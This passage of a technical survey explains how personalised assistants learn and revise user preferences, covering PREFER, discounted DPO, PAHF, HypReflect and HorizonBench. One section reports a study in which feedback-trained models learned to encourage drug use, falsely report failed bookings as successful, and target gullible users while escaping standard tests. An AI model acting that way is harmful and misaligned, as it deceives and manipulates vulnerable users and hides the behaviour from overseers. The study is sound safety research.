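A vector of weights has the same problem, with a step size in place of the forgetting rate. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises a product's reviews differently for each shopper. It sorts review sentences into aspects (themes such as colour or packaging) and gives each aspect a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It selects sentences that match the weights, and a language model rewrites them as a summary. The shopper then scores the summary from 0 to 1. Roy and colleagues consider purchases a poor substitute for this explicit feedback, because people often browse and compare products without buying.

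The system updates the weights by online mirror descent, which looks for new weights that fit the latest score without moving far from the old ones. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ wₖ log(wₖ/ŵₖ), where ŵₖ is the old weight on aspect k and wₖ the new one. The solution is to multiply each weight by a factor and rescale the results to add up to 1:

new wₖ ∝ ŵₖ · exp(η f̃ zₖ)

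Here zₖ is the share of the selected sentences' content about aspect k, f̃ is the score minus a running average of the shopper's earlier scores, and η is the step size.

Say Ruth is buying a saucepan, and her weights are 0.5 for durability, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for ease of cleaning. The system selects sentences for a summary, with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for those three features. She scores the summary 0.9, compared with a usual score of 0.5, so f̃ = 0.4. With η = 1, the first two weights grow by a factor of e^0.08 ≈ 1.083 and the third by e^0.24 ≈ 1.271. After rescaling, the weights are 0.483, 0.290 and 0.227. If she had scored the summary 0.1 instead, the weight on cleaning would have fallen to 0.176.

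The system keeps every weight above a small minimum δ, because multiplication can't raise a weight from zero. It also shrinks the step size over time, in proportion to 1/√(1 + at) for some constant a. If η starts at 1 and a = 1, the step at round 99 is 0.1, and the same enthusiastic score would raise the weight on cleaning only from 0.200 to 0.203. As long as no weight reaches the minimum, each score's contribution stays in the exponent permanently, whereas the running average discounts old scores. Early scores also count for more than late ones. That suits a shopper with settled tastes, but the system responds slowly to one whose tastes change after a hundred rounds.

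Roy and colleagues prove a bound on the system's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with using the shopper's true weights throughout. The loss in each round is −f̃ Σ wₖzₖ, so it is low when the weights match content that the shopper scored highly. If the true weights also stay above δ, then

regret ≤ (B + LV)/η_T + (c²/2) Σ ηₜ

where B = log(1/δ), L = 1 + B, c is a limit on the size of f̃, and η_T is the step size in the last round. V is the total distance the true weights travel over all T rounds. Small steps make the first term large, because the estimate lags behind the changes counted in V. Large steps increase the second term, because the estimate reacts too strongly to individual scores. For a constant step size, the bound is lowest at η = √(2(B + LV)/(c²T)), so choosing the best step requires knowing in advance how much the shopper will change.

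A system can have low regret without having learned what the shopper wants. If every summary covered all aspects equally, any set of weights would have the same loss, and the regret would be zero however wrong the estimate was. Roy and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that the estimates recover the true preferences, so they also compared the estimates with known preferences in simulations on Amazon reviews of beauty products.

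When the simulated shopper's preferences stayed fixed, updating raised a normalised measure of how well the selected sentences matched them from 0.10 to 0.40 over the last 20 of 100 rounds. In another test, the shopper's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The estimates followed with a lag, and their recovery depended on how the system chose sentences. A version that chose partly at random moved its weight to the new interest, while one that always took the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well. If the system keeps showing sentences about the old interest, it can detect a problem from the low scores but gets little evidence about what the shopper now likes. The size of this effect is uncertain because, in a separate test, the version without randomness gained almost nothing from updating with ten aspects, the number used in the drift test, but gained clearly with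 five or fifteen.

The simulated scores came from the same set of aspects that the system uses to represent preferences, which could favour the system. Roy and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with three judges that were more independent of it, and the benefit shrank. With a judge based on a separate part of one user's history, updating raised the average score by 0.0016, though the starting estimate was already very close to the target. The gain was 0.0047 with a judge that represented the sentences differently, and 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.049) with a language model playing the shopper.

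Using mirror descent may not matter much. Starting without any history, its average score was 0.701, compared with 0.696 for a Bayesian method using the same aspects, a negligible difference with three simulated users. A language model that only read the recent scores reached 0.474. Sixty-one people also compared summaries tailored to a given viewing scenario with generic ones, and chose the tailored summary in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. This supports tailoring the summaries, but the participants weren't using a system that updated a model of them.

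### Discounting old comparisons in a language model

A designer can also build forgetting into the training of a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer a′. It assumes that people choose between answers according to a hidden reward r, preferring a with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). DPO uses τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) as the reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before training, and τ is a constant. An answer therefore has a high reward if training has made it more probable. Let h be the reward of a minus the reward of a′. DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

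Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount to the loss:

loss = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

where tᵢ is the date of comparison i and T is the present. They call the method non-stationary DPO. Suppose people judge the same pair of answers once at each of 100 time steps, and reverse their preference after step 80. If the model can fit the judgements freely, ordinary DPO gives the new favourite a 20% chance of winning, its share of the judgements. With γ = 0.95, its share of the discounted weight is 65%, so the model learns the new preference. For a single repeated comparison, then, the method amounts to the running average with the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

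Son and colleagues prove a bound on the regret at time T, which is how much less reward the trained model earns than the best model of its kind, judged by preferences at that moment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features that describe an answer, and B_T a limit on how far the true parameters move in total. With d and B_T fixed, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Standard results for unchanging preferences shrink faster, as n^(−1/2).

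The proof assumes a simplified model in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising term. Features and weights must be bounded, and each set of preferences must correspond to a single set of weights. The original model's answers must vary enough to give information about every feature, and every time step must supply a minimum number of comparisons. The designer must also know B_T, because the proof sets γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)). With 8 features and 100 time steps, B_T = 8 gives γ = 0.9 and B_T = 0.08 gives γ = 0.99. The two forgetting rates in Ruth's example therefore correspond to a hundredfold difference in how much the designer expects her to change.

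B_T also includes temporary changes. If the flu shifts Ruth's parameters and recovery shifts them back, both changes count towards the limit, so a designer who expects many illnesses would choose faster forgetting. And because regret is measured against preferences at time T, a model trained on the fifth day of flu would score best by catering to Ruth's current preference for takeaway.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, discounting helped when preferences changed. On survey questions where simulated opinions shifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, the model predicted current preferences with over 60% accuracy using discounting, against about 55% using ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. In tests where one automated judge replaced another partway through, discounting's advantage reached about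 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most judgements. When preferences stayed the same, discounting and ordinary DPO performed equally well.

The exact rate mattered little in a small synthetic test, where accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The length of a sliding window, which uses only the latest observations, mattered more. The window did best when it covered just the period since preferences had settled. In one set of language-model tests, however, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which an assistant in use wouldn't know. More importantly for Ruth, every change in these experiments lasted until the final test. The results show that discounting helps a model follow lasting changes, but they don't measure how much discounting hurts accuracy when the latest data come from a temporary exception.

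Later work, such as Liao's *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), varies the rate of forgetting. Liao weights a conversational turn from k turns ago by exp(−k/τ), where τ now measures how long the memory lasts. The method shortens τ when the user's latest message closely resembles an earlier one, because corrections often repeat the words they correct, as in "I love X" and "I don't love X". Liao admits that similarity is an imperfect sign of conflict. "I still love X" would also resemble the earlier message, and would speed up forgetting just when the user had confirmed the preference. Liao gives the example of a user who loves spicy food and later has a stomach ache, which should change tonight's dinner but is a poor reason to forget that the user likes spice.

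Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address shifting preferences by training for the worst case among data distributions close to the one observed, instead of discounting old data. This method doesn't need the date of each comparison, but the designer has to decide how large a shift to prepare for.

### When a correction describes only tonight

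Corrections seem to offer a way around the trade-off, because a user who says what she wants leaves less to infer. The guarantees that Liang and colleagues prove for their agent depend on corrections. Their first proposition, described earlier, shows that an agent that uses corrections makes at most one error per preference change, as long as nothing else is ambiguous. Without corrections, its errors can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the user's preference changes once, at a random time, and her instructions look the same before and after, the agent can't tell when to switch. The proof shows that its expected number of errors is then at least about T/4, or 25 in 100 rounds.

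The second proposition covers fixed preferences that the agent doesn't yet know. Suppose that in a fraction a of T rounds, even the best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. If the agent asks nothing, its errors grow in proportion to aT. If it can ask k questions in each of those rounds, and each answer cuts the chance of error to at most 1/b of its previous value, it expects at most aT/bᵏ errors in them. With 100 such rounds and two questions that each cut the chance to a quarter, the bound is about six errors.

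The theorem combines the two. An agent that asks when in doubt and updates after the first error following each change makes a number of errors of order

K + aT/bᵏ

The proof assumes that answers are truthful and that a correction tells the agent enough to act correctly until the next change. The second assumption fails on the first night of Ruth's flu, when the assistant starts to plan soup and she tells it to order takeaway. Her correction is truthful and identifies the right action for tonight, but not for the week after next. The theorem can still cover her if the flu counts as one change and her recovery as another. But K then counts temporary changes as well as lasting ones, so a user with steady tastes and frequent exceptions could have a very large K. Liang and colleagues mention mistaken feedback as a limitation, but Ruth hasn't made a mistake. They also note that a preference may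 depend on context, and their remedy is for the user to correct the agent again after it gets it wrong. The simulated users in their experiments changed once and never changed back.

A simple count, which is not in the paper, shows how many errors exceptions cause. Suppose a user's preference has K lasting changes and E one-round exceptions, with each exception well separated from the others and from the lasting changes. There are two possible actions, and the user corrects every error.

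- An agent that updates at once makes one error per lasting change. An exception costs it two, one on the night itself and another on the next night, when it acts on the exception. The total is up to K + 2E.
- An agent that waits for m contradictions in a row, with m at least 2, makes m errors per lasting change. An exception costs it one error, because the next ordinary night resets the count. The total is mK + E.

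With K lasting changes and E isolated exceptions, updating at once produces K + 2E errors, and waiting for m contradictions produces mK + E. Updating at once is therefore better only if E < (m−1)K. With m = 2, lasting changes would have to outnumber exceptions. If Ruth has one lasting change and ten isolated takeaways in a year, updating at once produces 21 errors and waiting for a second contradiction produces 12. Waiting for a third produces 13, because waiting for a second already filters out every isolated exception.

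Her flu lasts five nights, though, and this changes the result:

| Rule | Errors per lasting change | Errors per one-night exception | Errors per five-night illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for 2 contradictions | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait for 3 contradictions | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Wait for 6 contradictions | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Judged by dinners alone, updating at once handles Ruth's flu best, because the assistant gets one dinner wrong when she falls ill and one when she recovers. Waiting for three contradictions is the worst of the four, since the assistant is late to adjust both times. But the assistant also uses the record for other decisions. If it cancels her vegetable delivery because she "prefers takeaway", one quick update could do more harm than several wrong dinners.

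### Alternatives to a single rate

One response is to keep two estimates. The assistant could use a fast one, with γ = 0.9, to choose what to suggest tonight, and a slow one, with γ = 0.99, to control the delivery and the written record. After the five takeaways the estimates are 0.47 and 0.76, so the assistant suggests takeaway but keeps the delivery. If Ruth then cooks for ten nights, they rise to 0.82 and 0.78. If she never cooks again, the slow estimate takes 47 dinners, counting the five takeaways, to fall below 0.5. Keeping two estimates can't distinguish an illness from a lasting change any sooner than keeping one, but it limits the early guess to decisions that are easy to reverse. The designer needs to choose both rates in advance and decide which estimate to use for each decision.

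Change-point detection estimates when behaviour changed, so that the system can discard earlier data. Suppose the assistant expects Ruth to cook on 80% of nights before a change and 20% after it. A takeaway is four times as probable after the change as before it, and a home-cooked dinner is a quarter as probable. The cumulative-sum test, a standard method, therefore adds 1 to a score for each takeaway and subtracts 1 for each home-cooked dinner, never letting the score go below zero. It reports a change when the score reaches a threshold. The flu triggers a report at a threshold of 5 but not at 6. At 6, a real change takes about ten dinners to detect, because the score rises by an average of 0.6 per dinner after the change.

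Between changes, such a detector can use all the evidence since the last change, whereas a running average continually discounts older evidence. But the detector needs a model of behaviour before and after a change, and a limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. It also compares only "no change" with "change". If the designer adds "temporary illness" as a third possibility that predicts takeaway just as strongly as "change" does, five takeaways can't distinguish between the two. Only behaviour in the following weeks can, and to use it the assistant needs some idea of how long illnesses last.

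If the assistant knows that Ruth is ill, it can keep a separate average for each context. The five takeaways then lower only the average for days when she is ill, and the average for days when she is well stays at 0.8. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) treats time in this way, using a reward that depends on the user, the item and the time period. The system can then treat a regular difference between periods as part of the user's preferences and doesn't have to relearn it each time.

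For this to work, the designer has to know which contexts matter, and the assistant has to observe them. Each context also gets less data. If Ruth is ill for five days a year, the assistant gets only five observations a year of what she eats when ill. The assistant also can't add contexts too freely, because almost any surprising dinner falls on a day with something unusual about it. If it filed one takeaway under "rainy Tuesday" and the next under "late train", it could miss a real change for months.

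Asking can be quicker than any of these. Suppose the assistant asks after the first contradiction whether it is a one-off, and the user answers correctly. Each lasting change and each exception in the count above then leads to one error and one question, for a total of K + E of each. If a question is q times as annoying as a wrong dinner, asking is better than updating at once when q < E/(K + E), and better than waiting for a second contradiction when q < K/(K + E). Asking is therefore most useful when lasting changes and exceptions are equally common, in which case it is worthwhile if a question is less than half as annoying as an error. With one change and ten exceptions, a question would have to be less than one-eleventh as annoying, because the assistant could assume that every surprise is an exception and usually be right.

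The assistant therefore needs a rough idea of how common changes and exceptions are before it can decide whether to ask. Asking also helps only if the user knows the answer. On the first night of flu, Ruth can't say whether she will still be ordering from the same restaurant in a month, but she can say that she is ill, which is enough for the assistant to leave this week's dinners out of the average for when she is well.

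## Experiments in which systems learn from simulated users

An assistant's record of a user's preferences is hard to check because nobody can look up what the user wants. Experimenters avoid this problem by using a simulated user, usually a language model acting out preferences that the experimenters wrote. They can then compare the preferences a system infers with the ones they wrote, or change those preferences at a chosen moment and count the mistakes that follow.

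### Inferring a household preference from three records

Xu and colleagues built Preference-based Planning, a benchmark of 290 household preferences: 75 about how to carry out an action (such as filling a glass halfway), 135 about how to handle things and where to put them, and 80 about the order of tasks. The main experiments use only the placement rules and the task orders.

For each test, a program picks a preference, a room and some objects, and a rule-based planner acts out the preference in a simulated home. The model being tested receives three records of this behaviour, none labelled with the preference, and then a vague instruction in a new room. In one example, the simulated person puts oranges, apples, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, a DVD and a pen on the table, and a textbook on the bookshelf. The new room contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. GPT-4.1, reading the records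 as text, put only the fruit on the bed. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, also put the pencil there.

Xu and colleagues propose InTU (short for "Inferring the Unspoken"), a method that separates understanding the person from planning. In the first stage, the model reads the records, the instruction and a description of the room, and names the preference that applies. In the second, it receives that preference without the records and writes the plan. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores for each type of preference. The scores are again the number of edits needed to correct its plans. A correct plan has about 16 actions for a placement rule and 36 for a task order.

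| Type of preference | Plan directly | State the preference, then plan | Plan from the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement rules | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Task orders | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

With placement rules, GPT-5.5 planned almost perfectly when given the true preference, so nearly all its errors came from lacking that information. Stating the preference first removed about 62% of those errors. With task orders, it still needed nearly ten edits when given the true preference, so much of the difficulty lay in planning a long sequence.

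The comparison gives the two-stage method a slight advantage, because its first prompt lists all the possible preferences and asks the model to choose one, while the prompt for planning directly has no such list. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the question multiple-choice. When Gemini-3.1-Pro, which watched the records as video, worked out the preference silently, its errors on placement rules fell from 8.72 to 4.56, nearly as low as the 4.28 it reached by stating the preference. On task orders, its errors fell from 24.51 to 15.73 when it did this silently and to about 12 when it stated the preference.

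Common sense explains some of the success with placement rules. GPT-5.5 named the right rule 82% of the time without any records of the person's behaviour, and 92% with them. For task orders, the records raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%, which is much stronger evidence that it learned from behaviour. What it learned mostly carried over to new surroundings. Its accuracy on task orders was 87% when the records and the test shared a room, and 78% when they didn't. Gemini, working from video, fell from 68% to 52%, which suggests it partly tied the preference to the room.

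These experiments test whether a model can learn an abstract preference, not whether it can revise one, because the person's preference never changes in the records. The planner also follows the preference by rule, so the records contain nothing like Ruth's flu.

### Learning from questions and corrections

Liang and colleagues do test revision. Their system, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), is the one whose theoretical error bound the previous section described. It keeps a separate written preference record for each user, made up of short notes. For every task it goes through the same steps:

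1. It retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene, and a language model extracts whatever is relevant.
2. If the request is still unclear, the agent asks the user one question and stores the answer before acting.
3. It chooses one of four actions.
4. If the action is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains personal information and condenses it into a note. If the note closely resembles an existing one, the model merges them and replaces the old note. Otherwise it adds the new one.

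Merging keeps the record short but may lose detail. In one example, an agent had learned that a user, Avery, liked herbal tea best, but iced tea when thirsty. Avery then said that coffee was now the favourite. At the next request, the agent extracted only the preference for coffee from its notes. Either the merge had deleted the exception for thirst, or the agent had left it out as irrelevant. If a merge can delete exceptions, a correction about Ruth's ordinary dinners could erase what the assistant knew about her meals when she is ill.

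Liang and colleagues built two benchmarks. In the household benchmark, language models play 40 people who ask for objects or want them put away. Each person's preferences depend on circumstances. For example, Alex normally drinks black coffee, but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shopping benchmark, 20 simulated customers each have preferred, acceptable and disliked values for three features of a product. The agent chooses one of three products or buys nothing, and a product with any disliked feature counts as a wrong choice.

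The experiment has four phases. In phase 1, the agent starts with an empty record and works through the training tasks several times, with feedback. Phase 2 tests it on new tasks without feedback, so it has to rely on its record. In phase 3, the training tasks return but the users' preferences have changed. The household preferences are reversed, so Alex now wants an energy drink when drowsy, and the shopping preferences are reshuffled at random. Phase 4 tests the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback.

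Liang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that had parts removed, using GPT-4o as the agent. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each version got wrong in phase 2, before the change, and in phase 4, after the change and further training.

| Version of the agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 67.7 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
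| Memory and questions | 45.9 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| Memory and corrections | 32.1 | 31.7 | 61.1 | 33.1 |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 29.5 | 31.2 | 58.7 | 29.7 |

In the household test, the agent that could ask questions but not receive corrections ended up performing worse than the agent with no memory. Once it had a note about someone's favourite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the note after the preference changed. The agent without memory made fewer errors after the change than before it, which shows that the outdated notes caused the problem and not any greater difficulty in guessing the new preferences.

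The shopping results are harder to interpret because every agent with a memory made far fewer errors after the change, including the one that received no corrections. The reason is unclear, but an agent with outdated notes may find nothing that matches them and buy nothing, which is sometimes the right answer. Comparing agents within the same phase avoids this problem. After the change, giving corrections to an agent that already had a memory and asked questions reduced its error rate by 14 percentage points in shopping and 33 in the household.

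Asking questions made much less difference to the test scores. When combined with memory and corrections, it reduced errors by a further 0.5 to 3.4 points. It helped more at the start of phase 1, where it spared the user a wrong action on the first request. The tests in phases 2 and 4 don't count those early mistakes, so they understate the value of asking.

The type of correction may also explain part of the gap between the benchmarks. A household user identifies the right action by naming the drink, as the theorem requires, but the shopping program only identifies the feature that made a product unacceptable. The agent has to work out a customer's preferences from several such corrections, and even the full system got 58.7% of shopping tasks wrong before the change. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1 reduced the full system's household errors to 17.7% before the change and 21.2%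 after it, but brought no improvement in shopping.

### Training a model on hypotheses about the user

PAHF changes its notes but not the language model's weights. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes HypReflect, a system that changes both.

HypReflect divides a user's history into chunks. For each chunk, a language model writes several hypotheses about the user, such as "may prefer short answers", and gives each a confidence from 1 to 5. HypReflect keeps the original lists from the latest four chunks, together with one refined list that covers everything earlier. The model compares these five lists, considers which hypotheses to merge, keep or drop, and writes a new refined list. Rewriting a single list after every chunk would be simpler, but each rewrite would start from an already shortened version, so mistakes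 can accumulate and recent events can displace older preferences that still hold.

To train the weights, the system uses self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher. Both versions receive the conversation so far, the user's request and the refined hypotheses. The teacher also sees the user's next message, which may reveal what was wrong with the answer. At each point in the answer, the student gives every possible next word y a probability P_S(y), and the teacher gives it P_T(y). Training adjusts the student to reduce

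Σ P_S(y) log(P_S(y)/P_T(y))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

Suppose a user asks for a list and then complains that the answer began with an unnecessary introduction. The student had assigned a 60% probability to starting with an introduction and 40% to starting with the list. The teacher, whose input includes the complaint, assigns 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.6 log 6 + 0.4 log(4/9), or about 0.75. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.15. The complaint provides the new information, and the hypotheses connect it to a more general description of the user, such as "dislikes introductions". The student can then learn to act on that description, as well as to improve this one answer.

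Hwang and colleagues tested three kinds of evidence separately:

- For explicit feedback, they simulated eight users with three preferences each about writing style. After each answer, the user commented on one or two of these. They trained a separate model for each user over 250 exchanges.
- For profiles, they trained one model on questions from 300 users whose conversations contained personal details and interests. Here the teacher saw the user's profile instead of the next message.
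- For choice behaviour, 624 simulated travellers repeatedly chose between flights. Some had unusual tastes, such as a preference for longer flights, so the model couldn't rely on common sense.

The baseline was ordinary self-distillation, which trains on the recent history without hypotheses. Each pair in the table gives the baseline's score first and HypReflect's second. For feedback and profiles, the score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judging model chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's. For flights, it is the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

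| Evidence | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | 87.0 → 86.3 | 84.5 → 88.9 | 89.0 → 90.3 |
| Profiles | 57.3 → 61.1 | 69.7 → 71.1 | 63.3 → 67.7 |
| Choice behaviour | 61.8 → 62.3 | 73.8 → 74.0 | 74.4 → 76.0 |

The flight choices are the closest of these to everyday behaviour, and the hypotheses helped least there. The untrained models scored about 41%. Self-distillation alone raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, and the hypotheses added at most another 1.6. The hypotheses helped more with profiles, but had mixed results with explicit feedback. A version that also kept a summary of the conversations beat ordinary self-distillation in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points.

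In the explicit-feedback test, the same language model played the users and judged the answers, which could favour systems whose answers that model tends to rate highly. Two other judges ranked the methods in the same order on a subset of the data, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

The experiments also give some evidence that repeated rewriting can make a user model drift. Gemma4-4B's flight accuracy was 61.8% with the raw history, 57.3% when trained on a single list that it rewrote after every chunk, and 50.5% with a repeatedly rewritten summary. The users' preferences had not changed, so the loss came from how the system maintained its record. But the two Qwen models each did one point better with the rewritten list than with the raw history, so rewriting doesn't always reduce accuracy.

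Hwang and colleagues gave the final lists of hypotheses to untrained models to test how useful the lists were on their own. Average flight accuracy rose by 11.5 points, to between 49% and 55%. This shows that the lists are useful outside the system that wrote them, but the trained models still did much better. Training seems partly to teach a general skill in using information about people, since in the profile test the trained models did about as well with new users as with users they had been trained on.

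All these simulated users had fixed preferences. Hwang and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work, so their results concern how a system accumulates evidence, not how quickly it abandons an outdated belief. They also warn that a personalised model may learn to agree with a user's opinions when it should only adapt its style, and that repeated approval could reinforce this.

### When users approve of answers that harm them

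Simulated users in PAHF and HypReflect approve of answers that match their preferences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a user's approval doesn't match their interests. Its experiments used models that are now old and fairly small, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

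The model first talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers as those users would. The training program labelled the conversations with especially good ratings "thumbs up" and those with especially bad ones "thumbs down". It then adjusted the model to make approved answers more probable and disapproved answers less probable. The adjusted model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped improving. Williams and colleagues did this in four settings:

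- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of encouragement.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- Users asking for advice were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and gave the model better ratings.
- In political conversations, users approved of agreement with their views.

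Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, often within a few training rounds. The therapy model encouraged drug use, and the booking model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, the model left out the dangers and so made users more likely to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe this incentive to influence users in their formal work on changing preferences.

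A model can learn to give harmful answers to the few users who reward them, even when most of the users it trains on don't. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting by making only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

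Pooled updating doesn't protect users from a weakness that the model can recognise, even a rare one. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. If the model has to treat everyone alike, honest advice earns an average approval of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.79, and encouragement earns only about 0.12. But if the model can tell the groups apart, encouraging just the susceptible users raises the average to 0.802. The gain is small because there are few susceptible users, but encouragement still earns the most approval from them.

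Such targeting is also hard to detect from average scores. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language matched the original model's. Its explanations didn't reliably reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

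The experiments tested two main remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it led to a subtler problem in the booking setting. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

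Williams and colleagues tested simulated users, in settings where they expected trouble. Their results therefore show what this kind of training can do if susceptible users exist, not how many such users there are or how often products behave this way. They found similar behaviour when training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to Llama. They also expected, but did not test, that the effects would be worse with a separate user adapter for each person, because the training could then fit that person's weaknesses more closely.

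### Changes and corrections that follow a script

Simulated users let experimenters measure errors that may not show up in records of real behaviour. Someone simulating Ruth could write two profiles, one with the comfort account and one with the lapse account, generate the same orders from both, and check whether the assistant claimed to know more than the orders could show. Experimenters can also measure preference change and model drift separately, because they know when the user's preferences changed and what the record should contain.

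Controlling the user in this way can also make the problem easier than it would be in real life. In PAHF, the users correct the agent's mistakes during training, and their corrections can include exactly what has changed. Avery, for example, tells one agent that "herbal tea used to be my favorite, but now I prefer coffee". In one of its prompts, PAHF instructs a model to detect preference changes by looking for phrases such as "but now" and "no longer like". Many of the household requests also mention the relevant circumstance, such as being drowsy. By contrast, Ruth might order takeaway without mentioning that she is ill, or eat a meal she didn't want because complaining is too much trouble.

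PAHF's results would weaken predictably if users left some mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a user corrects each wrong action with probability c, independently of the others, and the agent updates its record only when corrected. The agent then makes an average of 1/c errors after each lasting change in the user's preferences. That is one error when c = 1, as in the theorem, and five when the user corrects one mistake in five. Experimenters could measure this effect by having simulated users stay silent after some mistakes. People may also correct some kinds of mistake more often than others, which a simulation can copy only if someone has first observed how people behave.

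None of these experiments tests a temporary change in preferences. After phase 1, the experimenters could reverse Alex's preferences for a few tasks, without explanation, and then restore the original ones before testing. An agent that replaces a note after one correction would do well in the existing phase 4, where the change is permanent. In the new test, updating that quickly could leave the wrong drink in its record after Alex had gone back to the original one.

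## Tests of whether models notice that a preference has changed or expired

The simulated users in Liang and colleagues' experiments often announced a change in preference when they corrected the agent. Real people don't always do this. If Ruth became a vegetarian, she might ask for a lentil recipe and never mention that the old chicken recipes no longer suit her. Several benchmarks hide changes like this in long histories, then test whether the model acts on the old preference or the new one.

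### Changes that the user never announces

*HorizonBench* contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations with an assistant. Before any conversation is written, a program sets each user's preferences. It keeps a record of them and links related ones, so a change in diet can also affect the choice of restaurant. Each simulated life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, between two and five linked preferences take clearly different values. Language models then write conversations that fit the record. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may reveal them.

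One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, her record shows a preference for step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The model has to choose among a story, a three-step plan, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips and a sympathetic message. All five would suit the moment, but only the plan fits her current preference. The story is the "distractor", a wrong answer that matches what she used to prefer.

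The 15% figure comes from a 13-week study in which 160 people described experiences they had planned, rated six preferences that each experience might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That share would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four. Two weeks is too short to show whether a change lasted.

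The changes can usually be inferred from the events. For 60 questions, three annotators read the user's earlier preference and what she wrote about the event, and their majority choice matched the recorded new preference 86.7% of the time. Their task was much easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the event among six months of conversations.

### What the wrong answers show

The 25 models in the main test, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 54.8% and 51.3%. Every model did worse on changed preferences, but the difference was small compared with their error rates on either kind.

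Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. To remove questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, the benchmark keeps only the 9.4% of candidates that five models, four of them among the 25 tested, all got wrong when they couldn't see the history. The remaining correct answers therefore tend to look unattractive to a model that hasn't understood the user, which pushes scores below the guessing rate. When the benchmark required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

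The wrong answers models choose are a better test of whether they keep relying on old preferences. If models spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong answers, 25% would go to the old preference. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%. Out of 100 questions about changed preferences, the average model got about 75 wrong. It chose the old preference in about 22 of those, compared with 19 under an even spread, so reliance on the old preference explains only about three of the errors.

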